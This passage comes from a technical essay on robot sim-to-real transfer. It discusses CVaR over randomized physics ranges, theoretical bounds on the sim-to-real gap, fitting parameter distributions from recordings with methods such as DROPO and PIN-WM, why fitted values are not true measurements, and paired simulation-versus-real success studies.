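Here the shares $q_i$ can be anything, as long as no cell becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as the tester assumed. The kitchen's shares are at most 1.6 times the equal ones, so $\alpha=0.625$. The CVaR at that fraction is 42.0%, close to the kitchen's 42.25%. A tester who assumed equal shares and reported this CVaR would have warned the kitchen's owner without needing to know anything about kitchens.

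A tester has to calculate CVaR from success rates per cell or from a graded score, because calculating it from single successes and failures adds no information beyond the average success rate. If a policy succeeds in 85% of episodes, the worst quarter of episodes consists of the 15% that failed and another 10% that succeeded. The CVaR, which is the success rate within that quarter, is therefore 40% for every policy with the same average.

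Training a policy to do well in the worst conditions helps in some environments but not in others. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares an ordinary policy for a walking robot with five trained to maximize CVaR at fractions from 5% to 75%. It measures each policy's average score and CVaR in eight environments unlike those in training. With noisy velocity readings or delays, the 5% policy scored nearly twice as high as the ordinary one on both measures. The 25% policy did best with altered friction, and the ordinary policy did best in the two environments closest to training.

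### What a report should state

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance over a distribution of environments. A report on a simulated range of physical parameters should therefore state:

- the lowest and highest value of every parameter, with units, the nominal values behind any multipliers, and the friction that the simulator actually applies at the contact;
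- the shape of each distribution and the quantity it applies to, such as "log-uniform in mass";
- whether the program draws the parameters independently, and the rule that links them if it doesn't;
- any rule that discards sampled worlds, and the share that it discards;
- the training range as well as the test range, including the final limits if they changed during training;
- the number of episodes and successes in each cell, with the kinds of failure;
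- for failures found by a search, how many candidates the search tried and how the policy did on new episodes in the same worlds.

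## Does robustness in simulated ranges carry over to real robots?

Transfer from simulation assumes that the real robot and object behave like some world inside the sampled range. If they do, a policy that succeeds everywhere in the range will also succeed in reality. A high average success rate is a weaker guarantee, because a real object corresponds to only one point in the range. The gripper that squeezes with 20 N succeeds in 85.1% of the worlds in the slippery range, but at a friction coefficient of 0.3 it holds a 1 kg object every time and drops a 1.5 kg object every time.

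### A formal sim-to-real gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds. One of them, $\mathcal{M}^*$, has the dynamics of the real robot, but nobody knows which one. They define the gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the policy's expected total reward in the real world and $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is that of the best possible policy there.

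The formal gap is how much worse a policy does on the real robot than the best possible policy, which is different from the drop between its simulated and real success rates. A 2 kg object with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs a squeeze of 24.5 N, so a policy that squeezes with 20 N drops it. A better policy would hold it, so the formal gap is as large as it can be. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the object needs 49 N. If the motor can deliver only 30 N, every policy fails and the formal gap is zero.

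### The 2021 bounds

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over uniformly drawn worlds, and that this policy can use everything it has observed since the episode began. They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. This condition holds if an arm can push a puck back, but not if it has broken a glass. Without the condition, the trained policy can lose a fixed share of the reward however long the episode lasts.

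Their proof shows why the number of worlds matters. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in each of $M$ worlds, compared with the best policy for that world. The trained policy maximizes average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$ and its losses sum to at most $MC$. One world could account for that whole sum, and it could be the real one.

If some of the $M$ worlds may closely resemble each other, the bound is, up to a constant factor,

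$$\text{Gap}\le D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the number of worlds makes the bound about 2.8 times as large. If every two worlds differ clearly in the result of at least one action, the policy can find out early which world it is in. The bound then grows only with logarithms of $H$, but still with $M^3$. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so some dependence on the number of worlds is unavoidable.

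These bounds are informative only for very long episodes. The gap can't exceed $H$, because each step earns at most 1. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound is below $H$ only when $H$ is greater than $D^2M^3$. With ten worlds and a $D$ of ten steps, episodes would have to be longer than 100,000 steps, but an episode in the puck experiment of Peng and colleagues lasts 100.

A continuous range of friction contains infinitely many worlds, so Chen and colleagues replace the count with a probability:

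$$\text{Gap}\le \frac{D\sqrt{d_e H\log(\cdot)}}{\nu(\text{worlds within }\epsilon\text{ of the real one})}+L\epsilon .$$

Here $d_e$ measures the complexity of the set of worlds, the logarithm contains $H$ and another measure of complexity, and $\nu$ is the sampling prior. $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the policy's reward changes as the parameters move away from the real ones.

A wider range weakens the bound mainly by shrinking the denominator of its first term, which is the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If the real friction is 0.4 and the tester draws friction uniformly from 0.1 to 1.2, about 9% of the worlds have a friction within 0.05 of the real value. Doubling the width of the range halves that share. Doubling the widths of five ranges divides the probability by 32, which makes the first term 32 times as large. If the real object lies far outside the range,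 the probability is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

The second term makes the bound weak near a failure boundary, even if the range includes the real object. A small change in friction there can turn a secure grip into a dropped object, so $L$ is large.

### The 2025 guarantees for fitted distributions

Recordings of the real robot can put more of the prior near the real world. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a method that chooses the distribution $p$ under which the simulator is most likely to reproduce the recorded data:

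$$\max_{p}\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\right].$$

Each recording consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed, and $P_\xi$ is the probability of that next state in a world with parameters $\xi$. The paper proves that, as the recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the real parameters. The proof assumes that:

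- the real world is one of the simulator's worlds, and its parameters lie in a known, bounded region;
- the simulator's probabilities change continuously with the parameters;
- every recorded transition is possible under every candidate distribution;
- only the true parameters can reproduce the recorded behaviour.

Under these assumptions, enough data would make randomization unnecessary. The theorem holds in the limit of unlimited data and gives no estimate of how many minutes of recording a robot needs.

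The paper also weakens the assumptions. If several sets of parameters reproduce the recordings equally well, the fit converges to that group of candidates, and more data of the same kind can't narrow it further. If the real world isn't in the simulator at all, the proof gives

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}\le \text{Gap}_{\text{simulator}}+2H^2\Delta,$$

although the theorem itself states a factor of 4. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions. For an episode of 100 steps, keeping the extra term below a tenth of the maximum reward requires a $\Delta$ of at most 0.0005. Few contact simulations could meet that standard. If both worlds are deterministic and their next positions differ by a micrometre, $\Delta$ is already 1.

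### Outside the limits, or outside the simulator

The real parameter may lie outside the simulated range. Widening the range solves this problem once somebody notices it. In *Objectives as Policies* (2026), a vision-language model wrote programs for contact-heavy tasks and estimated the friction values that the system used. The researchers chose programs that had succeeded in simulation and ran them on a real arm, where 32 of 40 runs succeeded. They suspect that the friction estimates were far from the real values. With a 3D-printed cup, the simulation predicted a stable grasp, but the grasp slipped when the real robot made the same motion.

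The same experiment had a problem that no friction range could solve. The gripper always closed with the same force, and the simulator treated every object as rigid, so it had no parameter for how much a real object deforms. Wear can cause a similar problem if the simulator keeps friction constant, because a gripper pad can get smoother over a day's work.

Simulators differ in which effects they have parameters for. Peng and colleagues randomized the delay between actions, so their range could include a slow controller. In a simulator without delay, changing the mass or friction cannot make a command arrive late, although a wrong mass may partly reproduce the effect of the delay.

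### Setting limits from recordings

*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2023) turned fitting to real data into a practical procedure. In its main test, a Franka arm pushed a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other.

1. A person guides the arm by hand while sensors record the arm and the box. One recording of about 13 seconds was enough. The box has to move, because a stationary box provides no information about sliding friction.
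2. The program starts with a guess at the mean and spread of each parameter, here the mass, the friction in two directions and the centre of mass in two directions. It draws many sets of values.
3. For each recorded moment, it puts the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded actions under every set of values, and notes where the box ends up.
4. It fits a bell curve to those simulated outcomes and calculates how likely the real outcome is under that curve.
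5. It adjusts the means and spreads to make the whole recording more likely, and repeats steps 2 to 5 until they settle.
6. It trains the policy in worlds drawn from the fitted distribution.

The bell curve in step 4 includes an allowance for sensor noise. If the allowance is too small, the program widens the parameter ranges to fit the noise, and if it is too large, the ranges shrink to single values. Tiboni and colleagues raise the allowance until the error between real and simulated motion stops falling noticeably.

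On the real arm, their policies pushed the box to as close as 2 cm from the target and did better than policies trained on hand-set uniform ranges or on the output of two earlier fitting methods. The second task was to hit a hockey puck so that it stopped at a target. Their method and an earlier one, DROID, did equally well on it, and both beat uniform ranges.

The fitted distribution for the real box was extremely narrow, with a mean mass of 1.065 kg and a standard deviation of about 0.1 grams. The policy therefore trained on practically one set of simulation parameters, so the real result supports careful fitting more than randomization. Better evidence for randomization comes from a simulated version of the task, where policies trained on untuned uniform ranges outperformed policies trained on DROID's single-point estimates.

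### PIN-WM and the case against wide ranges

Li and colleagues fit an object's mass, inertia, friction and bounciness from video. A camera moves around the object to build a visual model of it, and the robot then pushes the object in a straight line. The program takes the object's shape as known and adjusts the four properties until the simulated images match the real ones. For training, it draws each value uniformly within 10% of the fitted one.

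The policies were tested on a real robot, with 20 trials per method and task. The two tasks were pushing a T-shaped block to a target and turning a mug upside down.

| Training worlds | Push, real | Flip, real |
|---|---|---|
| One world with arbitrary physics | 0% | 0% |
| Wide uniform ranges | 10% | 25% |
| Values fitted by ASID, an earlier method | 40% | 10% |
| PIN-WM's fitted values | 65% | 60% |
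| PIN-WM's fitted values ± 10% | 75% | 65% |

The fit accounts for most of the improvement. On the real robot, adding the 10% variation gave two more successes in 20 trials on one task and one more on the other, which could be chance. In simulation, with 100 episodes per task, it raised success from 92% to 97% on pushing and from 70% to 83% on flipping.

Li and colleagues argue that wide ranges make learning harder and produce conservative policies. To show this, they trained policies in simulation on ranges of different widths.

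| Training range | Push, simulated | Flip, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| True values only | 98% | 89% |
| PIN-WM's fitted values ± 10% | 97% | 83% |
| A quarter of the wide range | 78% | 61% |
| Half of the wide range | 56% | 43% |
| The whole wide range | 33% | 32% |

These results are strong evidence against training on a fixed wide range when the robot will handle one known object, but weaker evidence against wide ranges in general. The wide range was at full width from the start of training. That approach also failed completely in the box-pushing test, where DORAEMON's gradually widened ranges led to 67% success in simulation and 60% on the real arm. Li and colleagues also chose low friction for the simulated test to highlight the value of identifying it.

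A fitted range covers uncertainty about one object on one surface, whereas a hand-set range often has to cover a whole warehouse of different objects. Fitting a range for the warehouse would require recordings of a sample of those objects, but the result would still be better evidence than the friction range in *SIMPACT*, which came from a vision-language model's guesses.

### Why fitted values are not measurements

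Pushing an object across a level floor with acceleration $a$ takes a force of

$$F = ma+\mu mg .$$

At a steady speed, the robot only has to overcome the sliding friction $\mu mg$, so a 1 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.61 takes about 6 N to move, as does a 2 kg box with a coefficient of 0.31. When the robot accelerates at 1 m/s², the light box takes 7 N and the heavy one 8 N. Without a force sensor, that difference may be hard to detect, because a strong arm moves either box along the same path.

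DROPO's comparison includes a real example. Both methods fitted the same 13-second recording of the same box.

| | Mass | Friction (x) | Friction (y) | Centre of mass (x) | Centre of mass (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROPO | 1.065 kg | 0.387 | 0.921 | +1.2 cm | −3.2 cm |
| DROID | 0.826 kg | 0.444 | 0.665 | −2.8 cm | −2.8 cm |
| Search limits | 0.08–2 kg | 0.2–2 | 0.2–2 | ±3.2 cm | ±3.2 cm |

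The methods put the centre of mass on opposite sides of the box along one axis, so at least one of them is wrong. Along the other axis, DROPO's estimate is exactly at the search limit, and a wider search might have moved it further. The standard deviations are tiny despite the disagreement between methods. They describe how much variation the program needed to explain the recording, and are a poor guide to how far the estimate is from the truth.

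Li and colleagues call identification "inherently ill-posed" for the same reason. They tested its accuracy in simulation by estimating one parameter at a time, with the others fixed at their true values. In the pushing task, the fitted friction was 0.0305 against a true 0.03, but the fitted mass was 0.76 kg against a true 1 kg. A range of 10% around 0.76 kg ends at 0.84 kg, so it excludes the true mass. If the estimate behind the trained policy was similarly wrong, the policy reached 97% success even though its training range excluded the true mass. A position-controlled push depends little on mass, so this error may not have mattered.

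A fitted value can also compensate for missing physics. Tiboni and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot by making its torso 1 kg too light and fitting only the other three masses.

| | Thigh | Leg | Foot | Total of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mass (kg) | 3.93 | 2.71 | 5.09 | 11.73 |
| Fitted mean (kg) | 4.71 | 3.18 | 4.39 | 12.27 |

All three estimates are wrong, and together they make up for about half of the missing kilogram. The program also widened the distributions, because no single set of masses could reproduce the recording. Policies trained on these masses still did almost as well on the correct robot as policies trained on it. The estimates worked for hopping, but they would mislead an engineer choosing a motor for the foot.

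Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, found a systematic version of this error. Their controller pushed a T-shaped block by simulating many possible movements several times a second and choosing among the best. To handle uncertain physics, it ran the simulations in eight worlds with different physical parameters. After each step, it gave more weight to the worlds whose predicted block position was closest to the observed one.

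With mass and friction, the weights drifted towards heavy, high-friction worlds. Suppose the real block moves 2 mm between two updates. A light, slippery world might predict 8 mm, an error of 6 mm, while a very heavy one predicts no movement, an error of only 2 mm. The heavy world then looks like the better match because nothing moves in it. Dierking and colleagues conclude that mass and friction are practically impossible to identify within one planning interval, which was a fifth of a second in this test.

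They had more success with the contact margin, the distance at which the simulator starts to treat two surfaces as touching. The weights shifted sensibly, toward larger margins while the block turned and smaller ones during straight pushes. On the real robot, randomizing the margin improved the final position of the block, but adapting the weights was not clearly better than keeping them equal.

This error affects fitting to a whole recording less, because the object moves much further. DROPO can also run the simulator for several steps before comparing positions, which makes the motion larger relative to the noise. But if little happened in the recording, any method that scores simulated worlds by how closely they match it can favour a world where little happens.

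Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate each possible action under many plausible values of mass, friction and centre of mass, then average the consequences. This avoids committing to one wrong value, which matters most near a failure boundary, where an object stays put under one plausible friction value and slides under another. A vision-language model supplies the distributions, so their spread reflects the model's confidence, which may be misplaced.

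### Simulated and real success for the same policies

*Physical AI* recommends paired tests, in which the same policies attempt matching tasks in simulation and reality. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, and most found that simulation ranks policies or tasks fairly well.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlacek and colleagues | 3 models, 7 tasks, nearly 800 pairs of runs | strong correlation, also under each of 5 kinds of change |
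| *MolmoSpaces* (2026) | policies' scores for picking up objects, against 752 real tasks | correlation 0.96 |
| *X2Real* (2026) | one policy trained only on real data, across tasks | correlation 0.96 on general tasks, 0.84 with precision tasks |
| *SO-101 Bench* (2026) | the same policies in paired episodes | simulation higher by 9 to 31 points |

Simulated and real success rates can differ even when they are highly correlated. If every simulated score were 20 points too high, the correlation would still be 1. In *SO-101 Bench*, 57 paired episodes succeeded in simulation and failed on the real robot, while 10 did the opposite. The paper suggests treating simulated success as an upper bound, but real success is sometimes higher. In one *X2Real* task, putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones.

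Some of the difference between simulated and real results in *SO-101 Bench* comes from the mass of a bin. One policy put an object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. A tester who randomized only the held object's mass would have missed this failure, because the bin would still have been too heavy in every simulated world.

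A simulated test that is too easy can't be used to rank policies, as with the gripper's narrow range. *HANDFUL* (2026) compared nine grasping policies for a robot hand. All nine did well in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. Success rates fell less from simulation to the real robot for the policies with more stable contact.

None of this evidence directly tests robustness over a range of mass or friction. The paired studies mostly change appearance and layout. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran 30 trials per condition both in simulation and on the real robot, and changed the target's appearance and the objects' locations. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) matched nine tabletop tasks and changed images, instructions, layouts and objects. The benchmark of Sedlacek and colleagues varies object mass, but only at random,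 which doesn't show at what mass a policy starts to fail.

Few studies vary one physical parameter step by step both in simulation and on a real robot. A simple test would be to add weights to a real box, measure its friction on several surfaces, and run the same policy at each combination of mass and friction in both settings. Comparing the results would show whether the real robot fails at the masses and frictions where the simulation predicts it will.

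The existing evidence covers only a few points, such as the three real set-ups in DORAEMON's box-pushing test and the 7 and 8 kg boxes that Sleiman and colleagues gave their humanoid. The humanoid had three attempts per mass, so its real mass limit could easily be a kilogram or more from the apparent one.
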